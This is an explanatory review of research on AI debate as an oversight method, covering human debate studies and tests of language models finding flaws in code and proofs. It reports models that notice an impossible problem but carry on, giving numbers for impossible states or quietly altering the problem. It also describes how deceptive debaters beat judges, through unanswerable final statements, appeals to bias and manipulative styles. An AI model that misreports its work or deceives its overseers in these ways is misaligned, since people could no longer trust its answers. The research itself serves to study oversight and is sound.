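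Researchers also disagree about whether people are good at judging arguments. John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky cite a study of science problems that children often get wrong, in which confident children with the wrong answer persuaded classmates who reasoned better. Mercier and Sperber reply that confidence cannot explain why groups sometimes do better than their best member. Barchfeld and Sodian asked 170 teenagers and young adults to grade arguments about social problems. Only 49% of the university students consistently graded valid, evidence-based arguments above flawed ones. But more than 80% of the adults chose a sound argument when they had to pick the best, so they may have recognized good arguments even though they couldn't grade them reliably.

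In a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with nearly identical methods and opposite results. Each group thought the study that contradicted its view was much worse. Mercier and Sperber say that the participants were mostly producing arguments against a conclusion they disliked, not evaluating the study. This may be true, but it makes their theory harder to test, because if every biased evaluation counts as producing arguments, no experiment could show that evaluation itself is biased.

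### Debaters assigned to a side

Experiments on debate often assign people a side, whereas most of this research concerns views that people already hold. Wolfe and Britt's results suggest that assigning a side is enough to make people's arguments one-sided. But it may not be enough to make them attack the other side's arguments. In a study by Goldstein and colleagues, pupils who were assigned a side in an imaginary discussion could either answer the other side's argument or make a new one of their own, and they tended to make a new one. Mercier and Sperber suspect that the pupils did not care much about a position they had not chosen. A reward for winning might make up for that.

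If people criticize other people's arguments more readily than their own, an opponent can provide the criticism that a speaker misses. Mercier and Sperber describe this as an efficient division of labor, in which each person argues for one answer and the others test it. They expect it to work when people disagree but share an interest in the truth. Debaters in a zero-sum game do not share that interest, so the judge has to decide which criticisms are sound.

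Some of the criticisms will be unfair. Across Trouche and colleagues' two experiments, participants rejected their own argument 110 times, and in 34 of those cases it supported the right answer. Not all of these 34 rejections were unfair, since a person can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. An opponent who attacks that reasoning makes a sound criticism, though it may lead the judge away from the truth.

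Trouche and colleagues' participants only had to choose an answer and had nothing to gain by rejecting a sound argument, whereas a debater can win with a false objection if the judge accepts it. People who want to reject an argument can usually find something to say against it. According to research that Mercier and Sperber review, people spend longer on arguments whose conclusions they dislike, mostly looking for counterarguments. In politics, those who know the most tend to become the most entrenched, because they can think of more objections.

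## Experiments in which people debate before a human judge

Studies of how people argue rarely include a judge who has to work out which side is right. To test debate, several research teams have had people argue for true and false answers in front of someone who doesn't know which are true. In two experiments, the arguments did not help the judge. In a third, judges did better after a debate than after talking to a single adviser. The experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why only the third found a benefit.

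### People in place of AI systems

In 2019, AI systems could not yet hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people play both the debaters and the judge. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, except that everyone would know the debaters were human.

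Irving and Askell mainly wanted to find out whether people judge well enough for debate to work. A good judge can follow an argument they could not have thought of, and can drop a prejudice once a debater points it out. A judge who likes to hear a prejudice confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. Debate might therefore improve judges who are above some threshold of ability and make those below it worse. Irving and Askell did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

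A good test needs a question whose answer the researchers know and the judge does not, and a false answer that sounds plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts. A full proof of the right answer should be too long to fit in the debate, or the honest debater could present it and ignore the opponent. The judge should not be able to spot the liar from cues that an AI system would not give, such as a nervous voice or a long pause. The researchers also need enough questions and people for reliable statistics. Ideally, the task is realistic and involves a known bias.

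All these conditions are hard to meet at once. Irving and Askell built a game in which two people argue over whether a photograph the judge cannot see shows a cat or a dog. The debaters draw rectangles to show where things are, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. In one example, the liar says that part of a dog's floppy ear is a cat's pointed ear, and the honest debater replies that the head would then have to be where there is only brick. The honest debater won most of these informal games. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, since people find it hard to invent details that fast, though an AI system might not.

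Their informal debates between experts came closer to a realistic task. The debate in which the layperson believed the liar was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. BPP is the version of P that allows random choices and a small chance of error. The experts wrote the transcript with little input from the layperson, so that other people could judge it later without picking up on the liar's manner. But the limited input also kept the honest debater from learning that the layperson had misunderstood the question. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and a separate group of laypeople judged the transcript.

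### Practiced and unpracticed liars

Irving and Askell wanted experiments to show whether the *winning* strategy is honest, which is different from whether honest debaters usually win. Suppose 20 people each invent a different lie in answer to the same question. Nineteen of the lies fail, and one fools every judge. Honest debaters win 95% of these debates, but an AI system trained to win would learn to use the lie that works, and would then beat the honest debater every time.

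Experts may be especially poor stand-ins for a trained liar because, outside fields such as law, politics and philosophy, they may have practiced only telling the truth. Researchers can let debaters practice against each other and keep those who win most often, but there may still be a better lie that none of them has found. The result is also ambiguous when the honest debater loses, because a more skillful one might have exposed the lie.

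### Debates of one and two turns

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers, who read each story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer because the researchers expected wrong answers to be harder to argue for.

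The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and any help provided with it. The table gives their accuracy on the questions, about half of the total, whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story.

| What the judge could see | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Story only | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% |

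The quotations helped the judges, but the arguments gave no further help. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The accuracy of these 21 was no different from that of the judges who used the arguments.

The writers in this experiment only supported their own answers, without seeing what the other side had written. Parrish and colleagues thought judges might need counterarguments that pointed out specific weaknesses in the opposing case. They tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022).

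One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some passengers. The correct answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer inferred the bounty hunters from the ship's orders to keep its captives in good condition. A second writer countered that the story never mentions bounty hunters and that the masters wanted to study the passengers. A writer arguing against the correct answer objected that the argument for it hid the masters' ill intent, which was a fair description of the trap but no reason to reject the answer.

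The judges were the 16 most accurate of 32 people in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counterarguments. On other questions they saw only the quotations. Halfway through, Parrish and colleagues changed the payments to make abstaining more attractive, because the judges had been too confident.

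| Payments | What the judge saw with the story | Correct, first judgment | Correct, second judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Quotations | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Original | Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Favoring abstention | Quotations | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Favoring abstention | Quotations and arguments | 60.6% | 64.7% |

Neither the arguments nor the counterarguments had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The experiment had only 16 judges, so it could have missed a small effect.

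The counterarguments seem to have been good. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the writing from 1 to 10. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, while counterarguments averaged 7.9 for correct answers and 7.1 for wrong ones. The honest side's lead grew from 0.3 to 0.8 points once writers began to refute each other, as one would expect if lies are easier to refute than the truth. But the sample covered only four stories, and two raters typically differed by more than a point on the same text. The raters also marked writing down if they could think of something more convincing, which may be easier to do for wrong answers because there are more ways to mislead than to state the facts.

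About 90% of the counterarguments on the correct side clearly responded to the argument they were attacking, as did 85% of those on the wrong side. Even so, the judges were no more accurate afterwards. The type of question may be part of the reason. When one answer was plainly false, its defender was at a strong disadvantage, but on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two sides seemed about equally convincing.

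### Longer debates about stories the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues took their questions from the same set but used stronger debaters and a more demanding format. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Participants took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions and then stated how likely each answer was to be correct. Judges scored higher if they gave the right answer a higher probability, but lost a little for every extra round. Liars often took longer to write, so the software held back each speech until both were ready.

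The advantage of debate over consultancy in this study (84% against 74%) is based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). If the sessions are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 79% to 90% for debate and 65% to 83% for consultancy. The interval for the difference is about 0 to 21 percentage points, so the true advantage could be large or close to zero. The sessions were not fully independent, because people and stories recurred. Michael and colleagues also began the consultancies about four months after the debates, when some of the participants had changed. The difference was still just significant after they adjusted for differences between judges (p = 0.049).

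Debaters who had read the stories thought some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong official answer, which suggests that judges in these debates could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy.

Michael and colleagues attributed many of the wrong verdicts in debates to honest debaters leaving out evidence or judges not paying attention, but other causes were also common. In a third of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge stopped too soon, after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody had a chance to refute the reasoning behind the verdict. In 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to the judge's mistaken intuition, and in 17% the judge misread the question. Rhetoric and style swayed the judge in only 8%. In another 8%, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

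Even these debaters did not refute each other very thoroughly. Judges gave them an average of 2.5 for how well they dealt with the opponent's arguments, on a scale from 1 (no clash) to 5 (addressed all arguments). Evidently, debaters with competitive experience may still not answer each other when they can win by presenting their own evidence.

The liars may also have been weaker than a trained AI system would be. Michael and colleagues say their dishonest debaters may have missed the best strategies or given up too easily. Unlike the team that ran the physics debates, they did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but their questions were not chosen to test the limits of debate.

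### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in several respects at once.

| | Single-turn | Two-turn | Longer debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One argument per side | An argument and a counterargument | No fixed limit, 2.7 rounds on average |
| Debaters | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly experienced competitive debaters |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes per judgment | Quotations only |
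| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | Consultancy |

The most important difference between the two studies may be what each compared debate with. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the relevant quotations. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing advisers are better than a single adviser, or "consultant", who may be lying. Debate could fail the first test and pass the second, even with the same debaters, stories and judges. Lying consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, so a consultant is much easier to beat than a set of quotations chosen by both sides. Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw only the quotations.

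Seeing more evidence can't explain the results of judges in debates, because consultancies revealed about 5.8% of the story on average and debates only 3.5%. But the evidence in a debate is more balanced, because each side picks some of the quotations.

Only two of the possible explanations have been tested directly. In the single-turn experiment, judges who saw quotations did better than judges who had only the story, which shows that quotations help. In the two-turn experiment, one round of counterarguments made no measurable difference to judges who could look at the story. Similarly, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between AI systems. Neither result settles what happens when a debate has no fixed end. A debater who knows that the opponent cannot reply to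 the last statement can lie in it safely, but Michael and colleagues' debaters always had to expect another round.

No experiment varied debater skill alone. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model, replaced the human debaters, judges were about equally accurate in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%). But GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, so skill at arguing was not the only difference. None of the experiments compared judges who could ask questions with judges who could not. The expert debate about P and BPP suggests that judges' questions matter, but it is a single case.

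No one varied whether the judge could read the story at all. In pilot tests of the single-turn format, giving judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds to read made little difference. Even a minute of reading may be enough for judges to form their own view and pay little attention to the debaters.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges had no reason to prefer either answer before a debate about an unfamiliar story. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. On many real questions, judges start with an opinion, which may lead them to reject a sound refutation.

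Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of by whether the reasoning works. For example, someone may accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because roses are flowers, even though the same reasoning would show that dogs, which also need water, are flowers. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes, can have a similar effect. *Man and machine* (2026) cites experiments with written cases in which both jurors and professional magistrates showed confirmation bias, so professional experience does not seem to remove it.

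Recent experiments have tested how human judges with prior beliefs respond to debates between AI systems rather than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. They could ask questions during the rounds.

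Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups, from 64% to 71% for people with mainstream views and from 62% to 69% for sceptics. The advantage of debate over consultancy was much larger for the mainstream group (15 points) than for the sceptics (5 points) because, in the consultancies, the accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 63% to 56%, while that of sceptics rose from 59% to 64%.

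The consultancies also indicate roughly how often an attack succeeds when no opponent answers it. When the judge started with a wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched in 75% of 83 sessions. When the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge switched in 51% of 140 sessions. Unanswered attacks therefore succeeded less often against true answers than against false ones, but still about half the time.

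Rahman and colleagues also compared judges by how confident they had been in their first answer.

| Initial confidence | Wrong to right, debate | Wrong to right, consultancy | Right to wrong, debate | Right to wrong, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

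Only a third of the judges who were wrong and confident changed their minds after a debate, compared with more than 60% of those who were wrong and unsure. This fits the idea that people resist refutations of firmly held beliefs, although confident judges may also have faced harder claims.

Far fewer judges abandoned a right answer in debate than in consultancy, but judges did not correct wrong answers significantly more often in debate, at any level of confidence. Having an opponent seems to have helped mainly by protecting true claims from misleading attacks, and less by changing the minds of judges who were wrong.

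Judges may also respond to how debaters present an argument. In the single-turn experiment, every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ in length. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative styles of argument moved human verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

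A refutation can also succeed without changing the belief that made the lie plausible. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives the example of a person who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, and so finds it plausible that US policy in the 1970s only concerned research into them. In fact, the policy restricted an existing market. About half of the judges in this study started with a false general belief of this kind. After reading a debate, judges' accuracy on the debated claim rose from 41% to 58%, a statistically significant gain. Their accuracy on a related claim that the debaters had not discussed rose from 51% to 58%, which was not statistically significant.

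## Tests of whether language models can find flaws

A judge can accept a refutation only if a debater has found one. When people debate, researchers often can't tell whether a debater missed a flaw or noticed it and left it out. To test a language model, they can give it answers with known errors and count how often it finds them. Recent models find most errors in competition-style proofs, and with enough computing power they can break most of the faulty programs in one collection. They do much worse on research mathematics, and they report errors that aren't there.

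### Four tasks

Suppose a programming exercise asks for the largest number in a list. A faulty program starts with 0 as its provisional answer and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. This works for most lists, but if every number is negative, the program returns 0. A model could do four things with this exercise.

| Task | In this example | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Producing an answer | Write a correct program | Run the program on hidden tests |
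| Judging an answer | Say that the faulty program is wrong | Compare the verdict with the known one |
| Locating the flaw | Point to the line that sets the provisional answer to 0 | Compare the location with one that an expert marked |
| Constructing a counterexample | Give the list −3, −5 | Run the faulty program and see that it returns 0 instead of −3 |

A model that can solve a problem may still judge other solutions badly. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate when grading olympiad proofs.

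A model can also judge an answer correctly without knowing what is wrong with it. For example, a model that calls every program wrong will be right about all the faulty ones. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect answers rejected. A model that calls everything wrong scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

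*FaithSieve* (2026) scores judging a proof separately from locating its flaw. Binary accuracy measures whether a system can tell valid proofs from invalid ones. Exact accuracy also requires the system to name the first wrong step of an invalid proof. If the first error is in step 3 and the system names step 7, it gets credit only for binary accuracy. A debater who made this mistake would be right that the proof is invalid, but if step 7 is sound, their objection would be false and the opponent could refute it.

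A model can locate a suspicious line and still fail to construct a counterexample. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) requires that the input obey the rules of the problem, that a reference solution handle it correctly, and that the program under attack fail on it. If the problem says that all numbers are positive, the list −3, −5 breaks the rules, and a program that fails only on negative numbers is correct. A model can also find a counterexample by trying random lists, without learning which line is at fault.

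### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) studied whether models at OpenAI could explain the flaws they detected. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, and the researchers trained each model to write summaries, detect whether a summary had a flaw, and write critiques. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom but, according to the critique, should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

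To compare these abilities on one scale, they measured how good an answer each one led to.

1. For generation, they took the average quality of a single answer.
2. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and chose the one it considered less likely to have a flaw.
3. For critique, the model wrote two answers and criticized both. People checked the critiques, and the answer with the less severe valid criticism won. On tasks with known answers, a program did the checking.

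Suppose a single generated answer is right 60% of the time, the answer chosen by discrimination 75%, and the answer chosen by critique 70%. Discrimination is then 15 points ahead of generation and 5 points ahead of critique. The 5-point gap suggests that the model can tell some answers are bad without being able to say why.

Models were better at discrimination than critique on summaries and on logic puzzles whose answers must satisfy a list of conditions. The reverse was true for addition and for multiple-choice questions about a text. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize the style of a writer whose summaries often have flaws, which would help it discriminate but give it nothing to put in a critique. The comparison slightly favors critique, because the model can offer a criticism it is unsure of and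 let a person check it.

The critiques still helped people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues asked writers to plant a hard-to-detect flaw in their summaries. Other people found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see the model's critiques. The share of submitted critiques that were valid was about the same (73% without help and 71% with it), so there was little sign that the model had misled people into accepting false objections. Critiques written by people were much more helpful than the model's.

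Some models notice flaws without acting on them. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) describes a test with problems that have no valid solution, such as one about a structure loaded past the point of collapse. One of the older or smaller models gave eight replies that pointed out the flaw but continued anyway. Five gave numbers for a state that could not exist, and three altered the problem to make it solvable. Stronger models often failed because they never examined the false premise. This was true of 25 of the 43 false premises that seven of these models missed in one part of the test. Training a model to report everything it notices would not help in those cases.

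### Bugs caught and bugs invented

By 2024, models were catching more errors in code than paid reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize code. To get known errors, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other programmers then rated critiques of the code without knowing whether a person or a model had written each critique.

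Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

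The models also invented more bugs than people did and made more trivial complaints. Making more claims in a critique raises the chance of including the real bug, but also of including a false one. McAleese and colleagues' system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one using a quality score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage the critique criticized. A larger bonus produced critiques that included more of the real problems but also more false ones. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and included fewer invented ones, though still more than people working without the model did.

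Another test used answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of them, a second reviewer who saw the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no critique did so in 6% of cases. CriticGPT's objections were therefore informative, but about three-quarters of them did not reveal a serious problem. Some of those may have been valid but minor.

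False objections matter more when more of the answers are right. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. If it names a real flaw in every wrong answer it flags, it raises 24 sound objections and 14 false ones. Its recall, the share of wrong answers it catches, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its objections that are sound, is 24 out of 38, or 63%.

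If the answers improve so that only 10 of 100 are wrong, the same critic raises 8 sound objections and 18 false ones. Its precision falls to 31%, although its balanced accuracy is still 80%. To get back to 63%, it would have to flag only about 5% of right answers instead of 20%. So as answers improve, critics have to flag a smaller share of the right ones to keep the same precision.

Unlike a critic, a debater who has to oppose every answer cannot stay silent when it finds no flaw, so in the first example 70 of its 100 attacks would be on right answers. Whether those attacks do any harm depends on how well the other side and the judge deal with them.

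### Errors in mathematical proofs

Proofs written in ordinary language are a harder test than most programs because nobody can run them to see whether they fail. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had already graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the larger ones. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points on average.

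Small changes to the instructions had large effects. A prompt requiring strict checking of every step lowered the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 27.3%, because the model began to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent gap.

Naik and colleagues also examined cases where a model had accepted a flawed proof, and found two common mistakes. Sometimes the model repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. Other times it filled in a missing justification and accepted the proof as if it had been complete. A debater who did this would repair the opponent's case instead of refuting it. One of the study's prompts used this tendency to catch flaws by asking the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repairs were more than trivial.

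They then used an AI coding agent to search for better prompts. It found 12 that together led GPT-OSS-120B, another open model, to the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues conclude that smaller models have much of the ability they need but do not reliably use it. This result probably overstates what a debater could do, because a proof counted as a success if any of the 12 prompts worked, and the agent had refined the prompts on the same 140 proofs. Another model had marked the errors, and the researchers checked only 15 by hand.

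The prompts also led models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. At that rate, a model would wrongly object to about 26 of the 70 right answers in the example with 30 wrong ones. Naik and colleagues got better results by revising the set of prompts and accepting a proof if at least 8 of 12 judgments were favorable. On one collection of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

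Barkallah and colleagues tested whether models can locate errors, using three collections of increasing difficulty.

| Proofs | Model | Known errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems | GPT-5.4 mini | About 90%, with repeated runs |
| 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected | GPT-5.4 mini | About 60%, after eight runs |
| 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, with 24 errors that referees identified | GPT-5.5 | 54%, in one run |

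In the first two collections, the model only had to locate the error. In the third, it also had to give the right reason. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's objections there matched nothing the referees had found. For the research papers, nobody knows how many of the model's other objections were false, because the authors may not have noticed or disclosed every error.

Models found errors better when they first divided a proof into short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checked each module separately. One competition proof showed that a certain set could not contain both a number and its negative, but later assumed that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The second claim does not follow from the first, since a set could contain 1 and −2 without containing the negative of either. The mistake is easy to see when the two claims are side by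 side, but they were far apart in the original proof. On the 16 research proofs, dividing the argument raised the share of errors found in one run from 54% to 66%. This is only about three more errors, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Repeating the check had limited benefit. Barkallah and colleagues counted an error as reported if any run reported it, so extra runs could only add objections, whether correct or false. If each run had an independent 5% chance of objecting to a sound step, at least one of eight runs would object to it 34% of the time. On the research proofs, extra runs of GPT-5.5 on the undivided text found almost no further errors, which suggests that the model kept missing the same ones. This could be a problem for self-play, because a debater and its copy may miss the same errors.

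### Counterexamples to wrong programs

A counterexample to a program is easier to check than an objection to a proof, but it can be very hard to find. Shi and colleagues say that constructing one is often no easier than solving the original problem.

In 2025, researchers compared how well models solve programming problems with how well they find flaws in wrong solutions. They used 324 wrong programs submitted in 2024 and 2025 to Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model had to construct an input on which each program would fail. Codeforces does not reveal the non-trivial inputs that break a program, so models could not have memorized them. OpenAI's o3-mini could solve nearly half of the problems, judging by its estimated contest rating, but it constructed counterexamples to fewer than 9% of the wrong programs, even when it could run code. Some of this difference arises because the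 researchers kept only programs that a random search could not easily break, so the errors were harder to expose than typical ones.

Other tests from 2025 gave higher scores. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), the best models exposed the fault in about 40% of cases. Models do far better on an older measure, the share of a program's lines and branches that their tests run, where even a small model scored over 90%. But a test can run every line without exposing the fault. For example, the list 3, 5 runs every line of the faulty program for finding the largest number, and the program correctly returns 5.

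High scores can also mislead when many wrong programs share the same mistake. If 90 of 100 programs fail on negative numbers, one test with negative numbers catches all 90. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) describes a collection that keeps only wrong programs with different patterns of failure. The best methods for generating tests caught 60% of these programs.

Another test used programs from the Universal Online Judge, a contest site, that the site's users had shown to be wrong. With one attempt each, even the strongest models exposed fewer than half of the errors, but with more computation, success rates rose above 90%.

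Tools let a model test suspected flaws. Shi and colleagues' system, CodeHacker, can run the program it is attacking. For example, to check whether a program fails on networks with disconnected parts, it can run the program on a network of two isolated points. It can also calculate whether a number will become too large for the program to store, and write code that generates inputs too long for a model to write out. Experts examined a random sample of 600 of its counterexamples and found that all of them were valid inputs that made the program fail.

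With a check like this, a model can make many attempts and discard the failures before anyone sees them, so it raises no false objections. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one valid counterexample. A model criticizing a proof in ordinary language can't discard its bad objections as reliably, which may be why extra attempts helped a lot with programs but little with research proofs. Even with the ability to run code, though, o3-mini rarely found a counterexample.

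Debaters may not always have such a check. CodeHacker relies on a reference solution for the correct output, and an unsolved problem has no reference solution. For the list −3, −5, the judge can see that the answer should be −3. But if a program counts the possible delivery routes through a large city, the judge can't tell from the output whether the count is wrong, so the debaters would have to argue about that too.

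In mathematics, a computer can check a counterexample once the claim is translated into a formal language. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports on 1,058 such problems, which a separate model had translated from a collection based on textbooks of counterexamples. A model trained for the task solved more of them than general-purpose language models or existing theorem-proving systems did. But some of the translations were inaccurate, so a counterexample to the translated claim may not refute the original.

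### Whether the gap between solving and refuting has narrowed

Models have clearly become better critics since 2022, when their critiques were less helpful than people's. This doesn't show that refuting has caught up with solving, because models' answers have also improved and their remaining errors may be harder to find. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but also wrote more helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries. They saw no strong reason to expect this pattern to continue.

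A good test of the gap between solving problems and refuting wrong solutions would have the same model do both on the same problems, then repeat this with newer models. The 2025 test with Codeforces programs did the first part and found a large gap. The rate above 90% on the Universal Online Judge suggests the gap has narrowed for programs, at least when a model can make many attempts. But the two tests used different programs and different amounts of computation, and only the Codeforces test removed programs that a random search could break.

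GPT-5.5's low score on research mathematics is not good evidence that models are worse at finding flaws than at solving problems, since models did badly at both. Mathematicians had chosen the problems because no leading model could solve them when they were released, and 13 of the 16 proofs in the collection were flawed. Competition mathematics gives clearer evidence, because Gemini Deep Think could solve olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still graded proofs poorly. The newer models in Naik and colleagues' study seem to be better graders, although they judged different proofs under a different scoring system.

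Most of these tests also use accidental errors, whereas a dishonest debater would choose errors that are hard to find. McAleese and colleagues came closest to testing this situation. They asked the programmers who inserted bugs to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find.

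## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a judge

Finding a flaw helps an honest debater only if pointing it out changes the judge's verdict. To test this, researchers have had AI systems argue for true and false answers and counted how often the judge picks the true one. When exactly one debater is right, the judge's accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate. Debate has often raised this rate, but a second debater presents its own evidence besides refuting the first, so a higher rate does not always mean refutation worked.

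### Handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2018. The debaters argued about handwritten digits by revealing parts of an image.

1. Two debaters see an image of a digit from 0 to 9. The judge does not.
2. The honest debater claims the true digit and the liar claims a false one.
3. They take turns revealing one pixel each, until the judge has seen four or six. They may reveal only pixels that belong to the digit, and none from the blank background.
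4. The judge, a neural network that has learned to recognize digits from a few random pixels, gives each digit a score. The debater whose digit scores higher wins.

The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, using the judge's actual scores, so they played almost perfectly.

In the version above, the liar had to choose a false digit in advance. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as the liar's win if any of the nine lies worked. In a second version, the liar did not name a digit and won whenever the judge's highest-scoring digit was wrong. The table shows how often the honest debater won.

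| Pixels | Who moves first | Lie not fixed | Lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

For comparison, the judge recognized 48.2% of digits from four random pixels and 59.4% from six.

With four pixels and no fixed lie, the honest debater won 17.4 percentage points more often when it moved second. The second debater makes its last move after seeing all the others, and its opponent cannot answer it. The liar gained just as much from moving second, winning 49.0% of games instead of 31.6%, so being able to reply helped both honest and dishonest debaters. When the lie was fixed, moving second raised a debater's win rate by only about 3 percentage points.

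Making the liar commit to a wrong digit helped the honest debater much more. With four pixels, it raised the honest win rate from 59.7% to 85.2%, averaged over which debater moved first. If the image shows a 7 and the liar has said 1, the honest debater only has to reveal pixels from the bar across the top of the 7. Without that commitment, the same few pixels have to rule out all nine wrong digits.

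Even when the lie was fixed, it was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because debaters could not reveal the background. Most of a 5 also fits an 8, so revealing more of the 5 does little to rule out an 8. The honest debater could see a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, which would have refuted the lie, but the rules did not allow it to show that spot to the judge.

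### Stories the judge cannot read

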